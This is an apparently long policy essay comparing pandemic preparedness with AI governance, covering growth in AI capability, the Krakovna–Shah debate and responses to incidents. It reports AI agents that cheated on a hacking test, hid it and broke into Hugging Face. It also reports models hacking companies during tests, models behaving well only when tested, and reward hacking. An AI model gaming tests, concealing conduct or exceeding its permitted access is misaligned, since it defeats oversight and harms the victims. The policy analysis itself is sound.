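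Worldwide studies that adjust for age and unreported deaths disagree. Ledesma and colleagues (*BMJ Global Health*, 2023) found fewer excess deaths in countries with higher scores after both adjustments. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (*The Lancet*, 2022) also adjusted for age, but found no meaningful link across 177 countries between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. On balance, the early claim that preparedness made no difference, or even did harm, looks wrong. The evidence that it helped is modest, and it doesn't show which of the many things the index measures made the difference.

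The *Lancet* study did find a link with trust. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections and, where vaccines were widely available, higher vaccination rates. The link is plausible because nearly every measure against an epidemic needs the public's cooperation. In 1976, too, fewer people got vaccinated in poor inner-city neighborhoods than in the suburbs. A correlation between countries can't show that raising trust would have saved lives, since trusting societies differ from others in many ways, and nobody knows how to raise trust quickly. But it suggests why the United States did badly despite its first-rate laboratories.

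### What preparedness has achieved

The vaccine was the most impressive success of the response to Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorized a vaccine on December 2, less than eleven months later. No vaccine for the disease existed when the pandemic began, but scientists could adapt earlier research. Scientists at Oxford, for example, had been testing a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and put the new virus's protein into the same design. This earlier research was a kind of preparation, but it owed little to the 2011 strategy. Hallett wants more "hibernated" studies, which researchers design in advance and can quickly adapt when an outbreak begins.

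The better parts of the 1976 program were also adaptable, because they did not depend on whether the virus would behave as it had in 1918. Three laboratories identified a new virus within about two weeks of the first samples. Manufacturers produced tens of millions of doses by the autumn. The system for monitoring side effects, with some help from Minnesota, detected a risk of 1 in 100,000 less than three months after the first injection.

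An AI policymaker can therefore safely say that preparation has helped governments notice new diseases, identify them and produce vaccines much faster than they could have without it. The evidence that preparation reduces deaths overall is weaker, though probably good enough to justify spending on it. Little evidence supports the claim that a country is protected by having a written strategy, putting pandemics at the top of its risk register or scoring highly for preparedness, since Britain had done all three.

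The policymaker also shouldn't claim that a prepared government will know when to act. In 1976 American scientists detected the swine flu virus quickly but couldn't predict whether it would spread or how many people it would kill. Officials can build the capacity to respond despite such uncertainty, and decide separately whether to use it.

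## Compare how an outbreak and AI development cause harm

Whether a pandemic measure can work for AI depends mostly on how the harm arises and spreads. Infections and AI abilities have both grown exponentially, though at very different speeds.

### Why an outbreak grows and why it stops

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one patient infects. Suppose R is 3 when nobody is immune, and each round of infections takes about five days. Cases then triple every five days, or double roughly every three. Ten doublings take about a month and produce the thousandfold rise in the earlier example.

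R also determines what share of people must be immune before an outbreak stops growing. If R is 3 and two-thirds of people are immune, each patient infects one other person instead of three. An outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R. That is 67% for an R of 3, and 93% for an R of 15, which is typical of measles.

The formula assumes that people mix evenly and that immunity is complete and lasting. If a vaccine protects only 80% of those who get it, a country has to vaccinate about 83% of its people to make 67% immune. With Covid-19, immunity faded and later variants spread more easily, so the threshold kept changing. An epidemic that nobody tries to stop goes far past the threshold, because so many people are already infected when the population reaches it. With an R of 3, about 94% of people catch the disease in the standard model. The wave still ends, because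 the virus runs short of people to infect.

Because of the threshold, a health ministry can protect a country without reaching everyone in it, and can honestly call its emergency measures temporary. An AI regulator has neither advantage. Even if two-thirds of developers are careful, one of the others can still release a dangerous model, and the regulator can't expect the risk to pass the way a wave of infections does.

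### How fast AI ability grows

The best-known measure of growth in AI ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers give a model well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimate how long each would take a human expert. They then calculate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone.

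The model behind the first ChatGPT had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person about that long, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

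| What is growing | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Infections in the example | 3 days | 1 month |
| METR's time horizon, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 5.4 years |
| The same, since 2023 | 131 days | 3.6 years |
| The same, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.4 years |
| The same, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 3 years |

METR (2026) published the three middle estimates in January. They depend on the choice of tasks, since an earlier, smaller set gave a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days instead of 131. Estimates for single models are even rougher. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours but thought the true figure could be from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR has since added longer tasks, but it has mostly estimated how long people take to do them instead of measuring their times.

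No plausible correction would bring these doubling times near those of a virus. A week's delay early in the outbreak means five times as many infections, whereas METR's measure of AI grows by less than 5% in a week and tenfold in a year. Someone who says AI is now where Covid-19 was in February 2020 is therefore right that waiting is harmful but suggests the wrong timetable. Governments need emergency powers in an outbreak because legislatures can't act within a week. They can do a good deal in a year, so a law with scheduled revisions is usually more suitable for AI than rule by decree, except during an actual attack.

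Even specialists find slower exponential growth hard to follow. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the existing trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. A METR researcher published forecasts that January and wrote a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that the forecasts already felt much too conservative.

### Whether the growth will slow down or speed up

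An epidemic follows an S-shaped curve because each infection leaves fewer people to infect. METR doesn't fit such a curve to its data because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential anyway, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different predictions of where the growth stops. AI developers could still run short of chips, electricity or money, but a government can't plan around such a shortage the way it plans around the peak of an epidemic.

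The growth might instead speed up, because AI models help to develop their successors. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing how much difference this makes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was already accelerating the company's work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the researchers estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year.

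A small change in assumptions can produce very different forecasts. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, ten doublings take 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take about 23 months. Under the second assumption, though, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, and the measure would become infinite. That is impossible, so something must slow the growth before then, but the arithmetic can't show what or when.

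The cause of the acceleration also matters, because it may determine how long the acceleration lasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor Ramez Naam, cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growing spending and other inputs explain much of it. If they are right, it may last only as long as the funding does. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, so the two accounts partly conflict.

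### Ability is not yet harm

Like the index in Clark's lecture, a time horizon measures ability and not harm. Naam argues that the gap between tests and practice is large and growing. Using data from the companies, he calculates that models inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take about 16 minutes, and inside Google at tasks that take about nine. Estimates based on METR's measure are 33 and 41 times as long. Epoch AI reached a similar result by giving six models tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

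These findings are good evidence that AI is not about to do a researcher's whole job, but they are weaker evidence about misuse. A computer can check the results of METR's original tasks, and breaking into a network is the same kind of task, because an attacker knows whether the break-in worked. The unclear goals and office politics that make real jobs hard for a model matter less in a break-in.

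Harm can also appear suddenly when an AI model's ability improves steadily. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a government that counted successful attacks would see almost none for years and then a great many, much as it would in an outbreak. Testing the steps separately would give it an earlier warning.

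### Who gains when it spreads

Almost nobody profits when a virus spreads. People may lose wages by staying at home, but they don't want to fall ill or infect their families. In many places people began to avoid one another in March 2020 before any government ordered it, because they had heard the news. An AI developer, by contrast, earns money by releasing a model, and much of the harm from misuse falls on people who never bought it. News that a model is dangerously good at finding security flaws may even attract customers. Public information therefore restrains developers less than it restrained the public in 2020, and governments will have to rely more on liability and enforceable rules.

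The same incentives affect what people reveal. When Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence, they helped vaccine developers everywhere. The evidence that METR saw at Anthropic could help competitors speed up their research, and Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

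Governments have reasons to hide outbreaks too. After scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned travel from the region, which gave the next country to find a variant a reason to keep quiet. Richer countries could solve that problem by compensating countries that report outbreaks for lost trade and tourism. Paying Anthropic would not make its research methods safe to publish, so AI regulators probably need inspectors who can examine those methods in confidence.

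Restraint among developers is also more fragile than immunity. Suppose ten developers promise not to build a certain kind of model, and each has a 95% chance of keeping its promise. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep their promises is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. By contrast, if 95% of a population were immune to a disease with an R of 3, each patient would infect only 0.15 others on average, and the outbreak would quickly die out.

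The calculation applies when one developer can do all the damage, for example by publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons. It doesn't apply to harms such as spam, which would fall by roughly 95% if 95% of the industry behaved well. Where it does apply, governments can improve the odds by making each promise more reliable or by dealing with fewer developers. If each of ten developers has a 99% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all ten do is about 90%. With three developers at 95% each, the chance that all three do is about 86%.

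The assumption of independence is doubtful because developers watch one another. If they all kept the promise or all broke it together, the chance of it holding would be 95%, but a single breach would then end the agreement. A developer that suspects a competitor of cheating has a reason to cheat first, which makes verification valuable even to developers that intend to comply.

Some developers are trying to make joint restraint possible. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, as an indicator of their progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but notes that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. In the almost three years between GPT-4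 and GPT-5.2, the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly improved, while later stages of training made them far more capable. An agreement that limited only perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

### What past events can tell us about probability

By the usual count, the world has had four influenza pandemics since 1900, beginning in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, as well as Covid-19. Five pandemics in 127 years is about 4% a year, or roughly a one-in-three chance over a decade. Adding the 1977 influenza and HIV, both in Hallett's table, raises the yearly figure to 5.5%. With so few events, the true rate could easily lie between 1% and 9%, and travel, farming and medicine have changed since 1918. But a finance ministry can use even a rough figure to decide whether a stockpile is worth its cost.

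There is no such record for an AI catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, because none has happened. At the usual 95% confidence level, the four years since ChatGPT's release rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%, and they are also consistent with a chance of one in a million.

Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the yearly probability of an event that has not yet happened, but the estimate depends on the starting year. The rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. Counting from 2022 gives one event in six years, or 17% a year. Counting from 1956, when researchers first met under the name "artificial intelligence", gives one in 72, or 1.4%. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because today's models differ so much from those of 2022, and even more from the programs of 1956.

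Estimates of the risk therefore depend on arguments about what future models could do, and people who follow the evidence closely disagree. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some prominent researchers now fear a disaster within months. Most of the AI safety community expects the extreme dangers to be a few years away, and many people outside it reject its premises.

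Cost-benefit arguments for AI safety measures are much weaker than those for vaccines because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, but that doesn't mean the risk is small. Governments spend money to prevent engineered pandemics, which have no useful base rate either. For AI, they can begin with measures that would be worth their cost just for preventing ordinary incidents, such as fraud and hacking, which are common enough to count. A measure that makes sense only as protection against catastrophe needs a separate argument, and its supporters should state the probability they assume.

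### Other differences that affect policy

Companies choose to train frontier models, so a government can intervene before the hazard exists, as it can with research on enhanced viruses. Pandemic plans mostly begin once a virus is spreading, so a government that copied them closely would neglect its best opportunity to intervene. People who misuse AI can also choose their targets. A criminal can look for the hospital with the oldest software, whereas a virus infects whoever is nearby, so a high average level of protection is less reassuring for cybersecurity than for vaccination.

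Efforts to contain an outbreak and to restrict AI also do harm in different ways. People lose nothing when a virus stops spreading, so the harm comes from the measures used to stop it. The lockdowns of 2020 stopped schooling and work, and officials could reduce that harm with narrower measures, such as masks or testing. If a government holds back an AI model, people lose the benefits of the model itself, including its help in defending computers. A narrower measure, such as blocking dangerous questions about biology, keeps most of the benefits, but the protection then depends on how well the block works.

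Viruses adapt to countermeasures, as Omicron did when it infected people who had been immune to earlier variants, but they don't try to pass tests. If a swab test misses 20% of infections and its errors are independent, two tests miss only 4%. An AI model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well every time, in which case a hundred tests are no better than one. Models already find ways to score well without doing what the testers wanted. METR uses software to search its results for such cases, then has several people check the suspicious ones. An AI regulator therefore needs different kinds of evidence, such as records of what a model did in ordinary use, more than repeated tests of one kind.

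The harms people fear from AI are more varied than those of an outbreak. A laboratory can confirm that a patient has Covid-19, and statisticians can check the official death toll by comparing all deaths with those in a normal year. People worry that AI will cause stolen savings, failed power grids and engineered diseases, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, has warned that it could lead to the overthrow of a government. No single statistic covers all these harms, and extra hospital beds would help with few of them. A government that set up one agency for "AI preparedness" would have to give it expertise in banking, electricity and constitutional law, or leave most of the work to the bodies that already have that expertise.

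### Krakovna and Shah on the lessons of Covid-19

These differences all concern the hazard, but Covid-19 could still be a good guide to how governments behave. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued this early in the pandemic in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), which she called "fairly speculative".

Her argument is about a "slow takeoff", in which AI becomes more powerful gradually. She used Christiano's definition, by which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be dramatic, since it requires growth of 19% a year, compared with the normal rate of about 3%. Many people expected a slow takeoff to be safer, because institutions could learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem.

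Krakovna replied that institutions had all these advantages with Covid-19 and wasted most of them. Governments had learned from SARS, but those lessons didn't carry over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the disease spread in China, but most didn't use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. She added that with AI, too, people who dismiss the danger tend to look prudent, while those who want early action seem to be panicking. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved.

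Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made three objections. First, the pandemic created many new problems, such as worldwide shortages of supplies, whereas he expected the basic causes of AI failures to stay much the same as systems grew more powerful. Second, most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for Covid-19 but would be fast enough for AI, where he expected them to have several years. Third, the hope with AI was to prevent failures of strong systems by learning from failures of weak ones, so the fair comparison was with what governments could have done before anyone had heard of Covid-19, given what they knew then.

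Krakovna disputed how new the problems were, arguing that experts had predicted a respiratory pandemic, so planners could have foreseen that everyone would need masks at once. Shah mentioned the first long stay-at-home orders as another new problem, but conceded to a different reader that governments had also failed at known problems, which novelty couldn't excuse. Krakovna also argued that governments can prevent some pandemics, for example by limiting contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that they could lower the chance of a pandemic but said they couldn't eliminate it, and he doubted that they had been especially negligent.

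She partly accepted the point about time. Replying to someone who thought the pandemic resembled a sudden takeoff more than a slow one, she wrote that the events of 2020 were most relevant to an AI takeoff lasting months. She thought a better comparison for a slow takeoff was how little countries had prepared in the years before the pandemic.

Krakovna apparently returned to the subject after Omicron appeared. She noted that Britain had delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant so as not to "cancel Christmas", although everyone knew by then that early lockdowns worked better. But she thought governments had reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when the new warning resembles the old one, and that they might learn from limited AI disasters.

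### The exchange after six years

Shah was right that there would be time. More than six years have passed, and for most of them AI models were too weak to cause a catastrophe on their own. Governments acted slowly during that time, as Krakovna feared. Mother Jones reports that rules for independent audits are still being developed and that evaluators such as METR get access to AI companies only when company policy allows it. When the US government did act quickly, by making Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, it improvised by using export law. British ministers improvised in a similar way when they imposed the lockdown of March 2020.

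People now disagree about how much time remains. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff Krakovna borrowed, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He warns against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the crisis comes later. Shah's second objection no longer holds if Christiano is right, because a two-month delay would use up a large part of the time left, but it still holds if Naam is right about how poorly models do in practice.

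Shah's claim that the problems would stay the same has held up fairly well. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to collect bonus points in a boat-racing game by going in circles instead of finishing the race. METR's reviewers now look for tricks that reflect the same problem in far more capable systems. But developers have known about the problem for ten years and haven't solved it, which supports Krakovna's view that recognizing a problem early doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed.

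His point about prevention is harder to judge. Anthropic built safeguards against biological misuse before anyone was known to have used its models in an attack, the kind of early action he hoped for. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that such safeguards work, since most models may not have been capable of causing one. Governments have also acted on one warning that Krakovna thought they had ignored, that Covid-19 may have escaped from a laboratory. The United States suspended some research on enhanced viruses in 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

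A weakness in Krakovna's argument is that not every government failed during Covid-19. As she noted herself, governments differed greatly in how well they used the warnings. New Zealand, for example, closed its borders early and had very few deaths in the first year. This variation is less comforting for AI, because a careful country could keep the virus out by closing its borders, but that won't protect it from a model that a careless developer publishes elsewhere.

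Her prediction about consensus has been the most accurate. She expected more and more people to take the risks seriously but no general agreement until late, and that describes 2026 well. Some skeptics have partly changed their minds, but many haven't. The disagreement is also more reasonable than it was in March 2020, when anyone could see that hospitals in northern Italy were full. Cotra and Naam both start from METR's work and reach nearly opposite conclusions about the near future. Publishing the redacted evidence from Anthropic would help but might not settle the matter, because the researchers at METR and Anthropic who have seen it are unsure how to interpret it.

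## Decide which pandemic measures to copy for AI and which to leave

Krakovna asked whether governments would learn from limited AI disasters. One occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. The aftermath is useful evidence on six choices that people defend or attack by comparing AI with a pandemic. A government can wait for a warning event before it acts, concentrate on response instead of prevention, rank AI in its risk register, or count AI incidents as health agencies count cases. It can also treat a pause in AI development as a kind of lockdown, or support an international body like the World Health Organization (WHO).

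### Waiting for a warning event

A warning event, often called a "warning shot", is a limited AI accident or misuse that could prompt action before a larger one. Some people expect governments to do little until one happens, because politicians often ignore a danger until it has hurt somebody.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a careful version of this argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a London policy institute. They think competition between the United States and China makes binding international rules on AI nearly impossible today, and that a crisis could change this. They don't want a crisis, and they call their approach "second-best". They compared three crises to find out when one leads to lasting rules.

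The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the necessary powers and understood how bank failures spread. Governments agreed on stricter capital rules for banks and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new risks.

WannaCry, a piece of ransomware, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Afterward, Britain centralized its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no international body was responsible for handling such attacks.

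Covid-19 did by far the most harm of the three but led to almost no lasting international mechanisms. Governments argued about where the virus came from, experts became political targets, and countries competed for vaccines. The size of a disaster is therefore a poor predictor of what governments will do afterward. Wilkinson and colleagues name four conditions that matter more. The last column of the table applies them to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened four months after they published.

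| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | Covid-19 | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what went wrong | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| It harms all major powers alike | Yes | Partly | Unevenly | No |
| People trust the experts | Yes | Yes | Often not | Partly |
| A capable body already exists | Yes | In Britain, but not internationally | The WHO, without enforcement powers | In the EU, but not internationally |

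Three crises are too few to establish a rule, especially since the researchers chose them knowing how each had ended. But the worst of the three led to the least change, which suggests that waiting for a disaster to prompt action is a bad plan.

### What governments did after the break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

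Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its own models had hacked three companies during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Members of Congress quickly introduced bills. Senator Mark Warner proposed one on testing frontier models the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, and two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. In September the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management opened an inquiry, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

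President Trump dismissed the AI leaders' calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The accord he signed with the companies that month is voluntary. On December 4, more than four months after the break-in, Congress still had no clear consensus on the core of a bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

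The European Union already had a law, the AI Act of 2024, and the European Commission's powers to enforce it against makers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2. On August 29 the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, some about the safety and security of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, though lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

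This contrast supports the claim by Wilkinson and colleagues that crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones. It isn't conclusive, because Europe had fixed the August date long before the break-in, and more than 30 of the requests went to companies that had failed to publish summaries of their training data, which has nothing to do with hacking.

A warning also has to reach someone who recognizes it. Between May 11 and July 2, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's turned a German wiki for software developers into a message board. Four researchers later counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The public learned of this earlier, milder warning only after the attack on Hugging Face, and no government used it.

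One of the people who investigated the attack wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was a major warning and might be the last. This is one person's judgment, but a policy of waiting for the next warning works only if that judgment is wrong.

Waiting also leads to hasty drafting. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. But the bill covers only incidents that happen outside "structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. So the bill might not cover the event its sponsors cited when they introduced it.

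Governments can make better use of a warning event if they already have a draft agreement. In 2016 they agreed to phase down a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, and they could do so fairly quickly because an American-led draft had existed for years. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing a draft for AI too, with separate modules so that governments can pick those that fit the crisis. However, somebody would have to revise an AI draft every few months to keep up with new systems, whereas a draft on refrigerants goes out of date slowly because the chemicals stay the same.

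### Response and prevention

Proposals borrowed from pandemic plans tend to cover what to do after the harm has started, because that is when most pandemic plans begin. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, want shutdown switches and international expert teams like those the WHO sends to outbreaks. That emphasis makes sense when prevention is no longer possible, such as after a developer has published a dangerous model's weights.

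In the July incidents, by contrast, OpenAI had intentionally left some safeguards off for its test, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the disaster subcommittee, also accused OpenAI of continuing its test after it had detected agents misbehaving. Rules on how to isolate such a test and when to stop it would have dealt with all three problems before any outsider was harmed. Biology laboratories have similar rules, so biosafety is a better analogy here than the response to an outbreak.

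A government can describe AI incidents as disasters and still try to prevent them, as China's does. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, concentrate on the first two. They compare their approach to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. Under their proposal, developers would have to state in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for, what result would count as dangerous, and which safeguards they would then add.

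Choosing thresholds for AI is harder than the comparison with building codes suggests. Engineers learned what to require by studying many fires, but AI developers have almost no disasters to study. Anthropic had this problem when its biology tests could neither confirm nor rule out a danger.

Prevention can also take place outside AI companies. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, told the Senate about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had pointed the attacker toward the network that runs the plant's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. That precaution works against any model, including one published abroad by a developer no regulator can reach. Gaudette added that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks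 properly, which seems a more urgent problem than the lack of a national shutdown switch.

### Ranking AI in a risk register

Britain ranked pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register and still prepared for the wrong disease. People who want the government to take AI seriously could reasonably ask for fraud and ordinary hacking to be ranked high on the same register, because officials can estimate how often these happen. But a catastrophe that has never happened has no useful base rate, so its rank would mostly reflect whose guess the officials accepted.

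The British system also leaves out much of what worries AI experts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assessment behind the register excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and those that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. The second limit is not very strict, since an AI catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would still be ten times above it. The two-year limit is a bigger problem, because a government may need longer than that to train specialists or pass a law. Britain also classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a slow pressure on society, whereas emergency planners deal with sudden risks.

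Mengesha and colleagues prefer to ask what a government must be able to do whatever the disaster. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to switch the computers off, even if they don't know how likely this scenario is.

Their method has three steps. First, they collect scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each group they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. This gives eight combinations, and looking for a scenario to fit each one keeps planners from imagining the same disaster repeatedly. American emergency planners had that problem in the 2000s, when 12 of their 15 national scenarios involved terrorism.

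Second, they rate the capabilities governments could use. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed models". Raters ask whether a scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score how well it would work and its side effects.

Third, a government picks a rule for choosing among the capabilities. A cautious government may want those that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another may want only those that could stop a crisis outright.

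In a trial of the method, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was the rule that counts only measures able to stop a crisis. Mobilizing institutions could do so in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed models. The scenarios in which people lose control of AI were the most demanding, requiring as many as 12 capabilities at once. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 worked would be only 28%.

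These results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Rating all 65 against the full set of 28 scenarios would require 1,820 assessments from a single person. The researchers say they treat the rankings as tentative, and so should anyone who cites them. The finding that coordination helps in nearly every crisis is also close to what most people would have guessed.

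The method removes likelihood less completely than it seems to. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, the team chose the most severe one. Mengesha and colleagues admit that, without explicit weights, the choice of scenarios acts as the weighting. A finance minister who can afford five capabilities, not 65, will still want to know which disasters are more likely, and the method gives no guidance on when to start paying for any of them. It is more useful for finding gaps that are cheap to close, such as a type of crisis that no agency is responsible for.

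### Counting incidents like disease cases

Health agencies never see every infection. They work with late and incomplete reports, correct them as well as they can, and then declare what stage an epidemic has reached. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to do the same for AI. They propose six phases for each type of harm:

1. Nobody has reported an incident.
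2. Incidents are rare.
3. Incidents grow faster than use of the technology, and nothing is holding them back.
4. Incidents settle at a high level without effective countermeasures.
5. Incidents continue, but countermeasures reduce their number and severity.
6. Incidents are rare because the countermeasures work.

The researchers tested the idea on self-driving cars, for which good data exist. California requires every company that tests them to report any collision within ten days, and to report how many miles its cars have driven. They compared these records with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on news reports. If news reports were a good guide to accidents, the figures from the two sources would rise and fall together.

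The database and California's collision records barely matched, with a correlation of 0.12. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month from each source, the phases matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. Many months with no entry in the database had several crashes.

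The mileage figures matter as much as the crash reports. If crashes rise by half while the cars drive twice as many miles, the risk per mile falls by a quarter. In the California data, news-reported incidents stayed flat while mileage grew, so the rate per mile seemed to fall, though the decline was small enough to be chance. For most AI products, nobody outside the company knows the equivalent figure, which is how much the product is used.

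Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts have to interpret the counts. To show how, they read the news reports themselves and worked out when the companies Waymo and Cruise had expanded or withdrawn their cars. Some of those dates matched changes in the official data. This is weak evidence for expert judgment, because the experts were the researchers, who already knew the history, and because they identified changes in how many cars were on the road rather than in how dangerous the cars were.

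The same group studied deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. No official record tracks the technology's spread, so they estimated it from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects. By this measure, the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. Under the group's own six-phase rules, those months belonged in phase 5, which means countermeasures are working. The researchers chose phase 4 instead because they knew of nothing that had reduced the problem at its root. They may well be right, but the two phases call for different policies, and a reader who sees only the label can't tell that it was a judgment call.

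Labels like these spread quickly. The AI Incident Database published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as a "default business model", and four days later *The Guardian* ran an article that called the post a study.

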